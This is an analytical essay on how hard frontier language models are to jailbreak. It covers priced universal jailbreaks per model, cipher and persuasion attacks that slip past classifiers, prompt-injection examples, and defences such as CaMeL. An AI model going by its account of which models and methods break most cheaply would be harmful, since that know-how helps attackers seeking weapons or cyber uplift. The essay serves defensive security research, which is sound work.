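The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It used requests for help with biological weapons to compare two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the testers had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

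Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Davies, who leads this work, calls time a rough measure. His other timings varied widely with the model and the type of request. Breaking one model took about 5 hours for requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 5 hours to break and others about 30 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times quicker to break than closed ones.

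Most of these differences come from where companies spend their effort. A company may build a classifier for biological weapons and nothing comparable for fraud. Biology is also easier to guard in one respect, because the most dangerous requests have few harmless uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers. The Institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better on their own. Even within a well-guarded subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

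Seven hours of work at an assumed rate of $200 an hour costs $1,400, which any organised criminal group could pay. The barrier is that few people can do the work, and most of them have well-paid legal jobs. Safeguards at this level probably keep out the lone amateur, the subject of many biological-weapons scenarios, but are much less likely to keep out a government or a well-funded gang.

Davies, whose team has broken every system it tested, thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. His team's attacks have also improved. The second model faced more experienced testers, so the fortyfold increase in time may understate how much the defences improved. But a model that took 7 hours to break in 2025 might take less today.

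### The price in dollars

FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

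In July 2026, they tested these on the leading models of four companies, using requests in five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological or nuclear threats. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and then on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

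| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Experience raised the share of candidates that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5, but made no difference on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied such attacks for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard.

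The simplest way to estimate the price of a jailbreak is to divide the cost of testing one candidate by the share of candidates that work:

expected cost = cost per candidate ÷ share that work

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random candidates worked, so an attacker would need to try about 16 on average to find one that did. Finding one cost $58 on average, which implies about $3.65 per test. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% worked, or one in 56, and each cost about $5 to test.

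When no candidate works, the formula divides by zero, but the test still limits how common working candidates can plausibly be. If a share *p* of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is more than about 0.3%. So one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker choosing at random would need to test at least 333 on average. That average has no upper limit, because the true share may be zero.

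Timm and colleagues use the same rule in their appendix but account more carefully for what the attacker spends. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The cost also rises if the successes are all variations on one trick, since an attacker is less likely to find that trick than any one of several different ones.

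Finding a universal jailbreak this way costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and its most expensive by the appendix's method, at $206.

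The figure of $14,200 is less reliable than the others. It is the same in every case where random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the companies charge different prices for their models. It is also the same whether the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests first or runs all 103 every time. Screening should make the search about 13 times cheaper when nearly every candidate fails, according to the appendix's formula.

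If $14,200 is the right cost for an attacker who doesn't screen, the lower bound for one who does is about $1,100. That is 5 to 11 times the cost of attacking Grok 4.5, calculated the same way, whereas FAR.AI reports a gap of more than a hundredfold. The finding that nothing worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't depend on this calculation.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the models, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. In a sample, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders had identified, so the true counts may be higher. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, which matters a good deal to someone trying to build a weapon.

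### The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking tests.

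The two groups ran very different tests. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which cost too much to run on such a scale, but note that such attacks can work particularly well on the best-defended models. The Institute's testers adapted their attacks, and OpenAI gave them help that ordinary attackers don't get. They could read the safety model's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

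FAR.AI also tested single answers in a chat, sometimes with scripted follow-up questions, and did not test long hacking tasks. It ran its tests after OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the Institute had reported.

Even without these differences, the results would be compatible. If 3 in every 1,000 of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Skilled attackers don't choose at random, and they aren't limited to 67 known techniques.

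FAR.AI's result shows that someone who collects tricks from the internet and combines them will probably fail to break GPT-5.6 Sol, while the Institute's shows that experts with inside information can break it in hours. Neither test measured how long the same experts would take without that information, which is the figure that matters most for this argument. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reports that the privileged access probably sped up the work.

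Jailbreaks for biological misuse have become harder to develop, but there is little sign of the same change for cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. The testers again needed only hours for GPT-5.6, although their access makes the comparison uncertain.

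OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found got past the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company made changes. Yet the Institute expects more testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to the ones it found. Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE, told Kahn that patching the Institute's discoveries blocks those specific attacks but leaves others of the same kind possible.

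Cyber misuse is probably harder to make expensive because attackers and defenders send similar requests, as when a company checks its own software for vulnerabilities. OpenAI deliberately allows many such requests because it thinks they currently help defenders more than attackers. On difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber ones.

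### Switching to the weakest model

A more basic problem is that an attacker can choose which model to attack. If Fable 5 refuses to help him, he can try Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak cost $58. He only has to pay the lowest price among the models that can do what he wants. If a company raises the cost of jailbreaking its model from $100 to $10,000, his costs don't rise as long as a rival's equally capable model can still be jailbroken for $100.

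FAR.AI itself argues that a rejected attacker will probably try several models, and may give up, get caught or find one that complies. Getting caught is less likely than it sounds, because each company sees only the attempts on its own models unless the companies share what they know.

The value of this defense depends largely on whether a weaker model can do what the attacker needs. If only the two or three most capable models can help with some kind of attack, and those are also the best defended, the attacker has no easier model to use. Making jailbreaks difficult then delays the harm for as long as the adaptation buffer lasts, which is probably less than a year because open-weight models follow so closely.

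Some attackers also can't switch to a different model. Someone who wants to hijack a particular company's email agent by prompt injection has to attack the model that company uses. The same goes for someone who wants to steal a particular model's weights. In these cases, a customer or developer that pays for better defences benefits whatever its rivals do.

The gap between companies was still wide in November 2026. Gray Swan ran a public contest that month with 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. These were individual breaks, which are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks.

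But a company near the bottom can improve quickly. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in July, when the best model scored 93.08. In a later edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31 and ranked third. F5 Labs' scores and FAR.AI's prices measure different things, so the higher score doesn't show what a universal jailbreak for the newer model would cost.

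FAR.AI believes that every weakness it found has a remedy other companies already use. It has published a minimum standard based on those remedies, and suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet it. If every company met the standard, an attacker could no longer avoid the best safeguards by spending $58 on another company's model. But a government can't enforce the standard on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and those copies will remain the cheapest option for any attack they can support.

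## The case that the race can be ended

Some people think defenders can win outright, and they make two different arguments. The exhaustion argument is that a system has only so many flaws, so a defender who can find them easily enough will eventually fix them all. The design argument is that although attackers will go on deceiving models, defenders can design the rest of the system so that a deceived model can't do much damage.

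### Running out of flaws

Richard Socher, an AI researcher who founded the search company You.com, makes the exhaustion argument in a short essay, *AI Safety Paradox*. Many people expect cheap intelligence to help attackers, but Socher expects the opposite. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of possible attacks, N_d, and that blocking or exploiting one of them costs *c*. This cost is small compared with either side's budget and depends mostly on the price of intelligence. A defender with budget B_d can then block this many attacks:

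N = B_d / c

As intelligence gets cheaper, *c* falls and N rises until it reaches N_d. Suppose a system has 10,000 possible attacks and its defender has $1 million. The defender can block a tenth of the attacks when each costs $1,000 to block, and all of them once the cost falls to $100. After that, the attacker's budget no longer matters, because every possible attack is blocked.

Socher accepts that the argument fails if the number of attacks is infinite, or if costs fall for attackers but not for defenders. Defenders' costs are harder to reduce than he suggests. One of his examples is a superintelligence that prepares countermeasures against every possible pathogen. He puts the number of viable viruses at about 40,000, a figure he got from an AI agent. Designing 40,000 vaccines might become cheap, but people would still have to test and manufacture them. At an assumed $10 million per vaccine,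 testing and manufacturing would cost $400 billion.

Socher describes where the race ends, but not what happens on the way. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled an attacker and a defender who both search the same software for flaws. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a zero-day, which he can exploit because nobody has fixed it. If the software has N flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find A and D of them, then:

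expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected zero-days | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

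When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where larger armies help the invader until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. They doubt it applies to missile attacks on a ship, since the ship probably can't launch enough interceptors to block every path through the air.

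The formula also shows that a nearly complete search may achieve little. If the defender finds nine of the ten flaws and a determined attacker finds all ten, the attacker still has one zero-day, which may be enough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Mozilla is optimistic about Firefox partly for a similar reason. Attackers could once spend months of expert work on a single bug that the defender's tools would miss, but they lose that advantage if machines can find every bug that experts can.

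### When new flaws keep arriving

The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which discusses the model in relation to AI, includes the same condition when it calls the number of vulnerabilities finite "for any fixed system". But developers keep changing most of the software in use.

Suppose the program with ten flaws gets regular updates, and the defender can find and fix four flaws between updates. The table shows how many flaws the program has just after each update.

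| New flaws per update | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

If updates add no new flaws, the exhaustion argument works and the program is soon clean. If each update adds five, the argument fails completely, because flaws arrive faster than the defender removes them. If each update adds two, the defender removes the old flaws, but an attacker who searches quickly can use the new ones before the defender finds them. The developer can avoid this by searching each update thoroughly before release, when attackers usually can't see it.

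The example favors the defender because flaws usually get harder to find as fewer remain. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) assumes that the number found in each period is proportional to the number left. If five new flaws arrive each month and defenders find a quarter of the remaining ones, the total settles at 20, because discoveries then match arrivals. Finding half of them each month reduces the total to 10, but it reaches zero only if defenders find every flaw.

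Defenders also have to repair what they find. In Faghani's model, unrepaired flaws pile up whenever defenders find real flaws faster than they can fix them. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers also draw other attackers to the same flaw, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. These results are theoretical, but they show which rates a defender would have to measure.

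Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated tools would decisively favour defence if they found a large majority of flaws, and found them faster than new ones appeared. Mozilla admits in a footnote that this might not happen. As AI writes more code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could become more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them.

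### Why language models are harder to exhaust

When a developer fixes an ordinary software bug properly, nobody can use it again. The formula depends on this, since it treats any flaw the defender has found as worthless to the attacker. But blocking one jailbreak often leaves similar ones working. David C warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

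A model has a finite number of possible inputs because it accepts only a limited amount of text, but there are too many for any defender to check one by one, however cheap AI becomes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

The exhaustion argument is stronger when applied to underlying weaknesses rather than individual inputs. Training or a good classifier can block many inputs at once, and SecPO's success against adaptive attacks suggests that many prompt injections exploit the same weakness. If a few hundred weaknesses explained every jailbreak, a company might be able to fix them all. But nobody knows how to count them. When a red team stops finding attacks, the company can't tell whether none are left or whether a stronger attacker would find more, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

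### Keeping commands and data apart

Engineers beat SQL injection by separating database commands from visitors' text, not by listing every possible attack. The weakness arose when a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command. A visitor asked for a name could type part of a command instead, and the database would run it. Security researchers described the problem in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with a blank in it and the website sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

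Language models have no equivalent of that blank. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that this reduces the risk without eliminating it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges can trick into using its greater privileges on their behalf. David C therefore recommends limiting what a model can do.

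*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such limits. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model does the whole job, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then make that model count it as an invoice, but it can't do anything else.

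The drawback is that each agent can do only certain kinds of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which applies the same rule to a wider range of tasks. Suppose a user asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss.

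1. A planning model reads her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss's address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step involves making sense of untrusted text, such as formatting the calendar entries, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, such as *x*. The planning model can use *x* in its program but never sees what *x* contains.
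4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and copies the labels to anything derived from it. Before each action, it checks the labels against a policy. For example, it might refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

An attacker might send the user a calendar invitation with an instruction to forward all her email to him. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards email, and nothing in the calendar can add one. The attacker could still change what the boss reads, because the text of the message comes from the calendar.

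### What the protection costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL and their own later design, Randori, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They combined each task with nine prompt injections and ran each combination three times, although some CaMeL runs did not finish. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model.

| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks resisted |
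|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

Separating the planner from untrusted data stopped nearly every attack by itself. The policies stopped the rest, but they also blocked almost half of the work CaMeL could otherwise do. The benchmark makes the separation look slightly more effective than it is, because in two-thirds of the combinations the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. The completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more in either direction because there were so few tasks.

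The policies interfere with some legitimate tasks because those tasks look just like attacks. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to send money to an account specified in untrusted text, which the policy exists to prevent. Randori lets the planning model make exceptions, but only before it has seen any outside data. It also tests its program on a simulated bank before using the real one.

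Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Labels can't help here, because the user has told the agent to trust the file. Randori blocked this attack when Garby and colleagues removed its ability to make exceptions. Task completion then fell from 65% to 54% on one of the two models they tested this way, and from 75% to 63% on the other.

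Better models may help agents complete more tasks under such defenses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data but plans one step at a time. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

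The loss of performance is much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The paper reports that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure is based on 109 tasks that an undefended Claude agent had completed, with five attempts allowed at each. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt.

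It also remained open to a different attack, in which the attacker can't add a step but can trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch. In one test, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to a malicious website. Policies help little here because "click here" could mean anything, unlike "send an email". Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's code and against another model, but attacks got past both checks.

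Developers can also accept weaker protection in return for more flexibility. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to another agent, which does the work. Shorter hints leave less room for an attack but also carry less useful information. The design substantially reduced successful attacks and kept much of the original agent's usefulness, but the paper offers no proof that a stronger attack would fail.

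### What researchers have proved

A design such as CaMeL is only as secure as its interpreter. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak through CaMeL's interpreter despite the policies. In one, an attacker could infer a secret from a step the program had skipped, because the interpreter labels only the results of steps it runs.

But an interpreter is a much better candidate for the exhaustion argument than a language model, because it is a fairly small piece of ordinary software that people can examine completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted version of Python that CaMeL uses with a language designed for security, because some of Python's features make strong guarantees difficult. Garby and colleagues built such a language and gave a computer-checked proof that secret data in its programs can't affect public results, apart from what an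 observer could learn from whether a program finishes. A system can therefore be designed so that much of its security depends on a program people can check completely, rather than on a model with countless possible inputs.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a similar result for a simpler defence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. An injection then can't leak anything that the user's task wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof covers every wording of the attack, but it assumes that each injection triggers only one action and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

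The timing of the withdrawal matters. If an agent loses the ability to send messages only after it has read a stranger's email and then looked up a password, an instruction in the email could make it send the password first. Withdrawing the tool earlier prevents this, but then the agent can't reply to the email. Dongol points out that a system that refused every action would also pass his test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. His proof covers only leaks, not an injection that makes an agent delete the user's files.

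### Which threats the arguments cover

The exhaustion argument works best for the ordinary software around a model, including the software on the servers that store its weights. If a company could find and fix every flaw in that software, outsiders would have a much harder time stealing the weights. Those fixes would not stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights, nor would they stop distillation, since the attacker uses the service like any other customer.

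The design argument applies mainly to prompt injection and partly to poisoned training data. Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover a model with a hidden trigger. Garby and colleagues' guarantee covers even a fully compromised planning model, which can't get past the policies on its tools if the program makes no exceptions for untrusted data. The model could still do the user's task badly or take a harmful action that the policies allow.

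Neither argument applies well to jailbreaks. CaMeL and similar designs protect a user from other people's instructions, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If he asks how to make a weapon, the plan has one step, answering him, and involves no untrusted data. Taking away the model's tools may prevent it from carrying out a cyberattack for him, but not from explaining how to do it. He can then carry out the attack himself, outside any system the company controls.

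## Do new models weaken existing defences?

A new model can weaken a defence even if the defence itself stays the same. Suppose a company protects its chatbot with a classifier that reads every conversation. The company then moves the chatbot to a more capable model that can converse in a cipher the classifier can't read, so users can now get round the classifier. The UK AI Security Institute gives this as one way a more capable system can become easier to attack when its developer doesn't improve the defences to match.

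How well a defence carries over to a new model depends on how closely it is tied to the old one. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the developer has to repeat it for each new model and may get a different result. The probe in Anthropic's latest classifiers reads the main model's internal activations, so a new model needs a new probe. A classifier that reads only text can be reused unchanged, though it may be unable to interpret some text that the new model can. The interpreter in a design such as CaMeL doesn't depend on which model wrote the plan.

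### Capability and robustness

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute used a public contest, the Agent Security Challenge, to collect a lot of evidence on whether cleverer models are harder to trick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Each job came with rules, such as never showing one patient another patient's records, and the contestants tried to make the model break them. They could pose as users or hide instructions in material the model read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model broke the rules repeatedly.

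The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Within ten tries, the attacks succeeded against most models in nearly every job. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so attackers had never practised on them, but the attacks still worked.

The Institute compared how often these attacks succeeded on each model with the model's capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A straight-line relation with GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in the attacks' success rates (R² = 0.097). Predicting each model's rate from its score would typically give errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time.

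More capable models tended to be slightly more robust. With only about 19 models, the true relation could be much stronger than the measured one, or absent, so the result rules out a tight link between capability and robustness but not a moderate one. Comparisons between individual models also suggest that the link is not tight. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Letting a model reason for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

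In a later contest that tested newer models against prompt injection alone, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the most capable models in the contest. These rates probably overstate the danger of any single attempt, because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing the injection, which real attackers usually can't do.

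Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that a model's family predicted its robustness to attacks far better than its capability did. Within a family, more capable models tended to be more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude 4.5 models, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted replayed attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

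Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A developer whose new model is the most robust on the market therefore learns little by testing it with attacks that worked on its rivals. An attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably use the same attack on the others.

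Gray Swan has continued the contest, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios for every round, so a lower success rate in a later round may be due to harder scenarios rather than better models.

### Why some recent models are much harder to break

The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that capability and robustness are only weakly linked. It ran 13 published jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that recent models are far more robust than early ones. Here are eight of the ten models.

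| Model | Year | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 2024 | 61.6% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% |

The figures for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support the conclusion, but those for DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B don't. Both models were about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5, despite being much more capable. Alibaba's Qwen models even became easier to jailbreak. One of the 13 methods never worked on Qwen2.5-Max but worked on Qwen3-235B 95% of the time.

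The two findings are compatible because companies have put different amounts of work into safeguards. Some have done a lot since 2023, and their models have become harder to break. Others have made their models more capable without doing the same work. Comparing one careful company's old and new models therefore shows a large improvement, while comparing many companies' models at one time shows little relation between capability and robustness. The UK AI Security Institute gives the same explanation for the differences it found in its own tests.

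The survey probably also overstates the improvement. Xu and colleagues found that developers training newer models on the survey's harmful requests couldn't explain all of the gain. But developers could also have trained against the 13 methods, several of which date from 2023, whereas contestants in the Agent Security Challenge could invent new ones. Even among the older methods, one from 2023 still succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.5% of the time.

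The survey also has some evidence of the cipher problem. An attack that holds the conversation in cipher worked 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 42.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because the older model was worse at following the cipher. That can't fully explain the results, though, because the same attack worked 68% of the time on Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model.

### From one version to the next

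Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these complications. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 and with Fable 5.1, a smaller update that followed some months later.

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults to malware. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks, with no human help. He ran two kinds of attack on all three Claude models. In tree search, the attacking model keeps rewriting its most promising attempts. In the persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once, for example by adding a professional reason for asking, and gets no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

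| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was about twice as hard to break as Opus 4.8. The testing group 0DIN also counted far fewer working jailbreaks on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. But Fable 5.1 was easier to break than either.

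Part of Fable 5's lead came from giving no reply to 44% of the attempts, since a judge can't mark an empty reply as harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 remained much more robust to persuasion among the attempts it answered, and Fable 5.1 was almost fourteen times as easy to persuade as Fable 5.

Franco changed the attacking model between the two rounds, so some of the rise may reflect a better attacker. He stands by the direction of the change but not its size. On requests that endanger children, tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which suggests that the attacker doesn't explain everything, since a stronger one is unlikely to lower the success rate. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 does slightly worse if one or two judges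 are enough to count an attack as successful. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three however many judges have to agree. Franco also tested the models without the full filters and monitoring of a commercial product, and those protections would lower the success rates for all three.

The changes varied widely by subject. In cybersecurity, the combined success rate fell from 9.24% on Opus 4.8 to 0.28% on Fable 5, then rose to only 1.17% on Fable 5.1. For fraud and other economic crime, persuasion worked 4.9% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.5% on Fable 5 and 15.7% on Fable 5.1. A team that had retested only the cybersecurity requests would have concluded that the update was nearly as safe as the model it replaced.

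Defences also changed unevenly at xAI, the developer of Grok. Timm and colleagues, who put prices on universal jailbreaks for four companies' models, also tested some earlier versions. When an expert chose the combinations of techniques, ten of the 500 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which include chemical weapons and hacking, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks in total on Grok 4.5. These results are consistent with xAI adding or improving a safeguard for biology and leaving the rest alone, but the tests can't show what it did.

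Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. This is compatible with Franco's results because he counted single harmful answers rather than universal jailbreaks, and his tree search adapted to the model's replies.

### Less time to test each version

If robustness can fall with a minor update, testers have to check every version in every subject that matters. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now have days to study a model before its release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

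A shorter testing window matters more as defences improve. A flaw that an expert can find in ten minutes will turn up even in a short test. But the one attack that got every answer out of Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. A tester working 40 hours a week could put in that time within three weeks, but would have worked only 24 hours after three days. When a model is well defended, testers may find nothing in a short test simply because they ran out of time.

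A company could make up for the lost time by using more testers at once, but testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on the number of requests, and Axios reports that they reach the cap quickly. An adaptive attack that makes hundreds of tries on each of many tasks reaches it much sooner than a fixed list of old jailbreaks does. Testers short of time and requests will therefore be tempted to use fixed attacks, which are the least useful for judging whether a model can resist a determined attacker.

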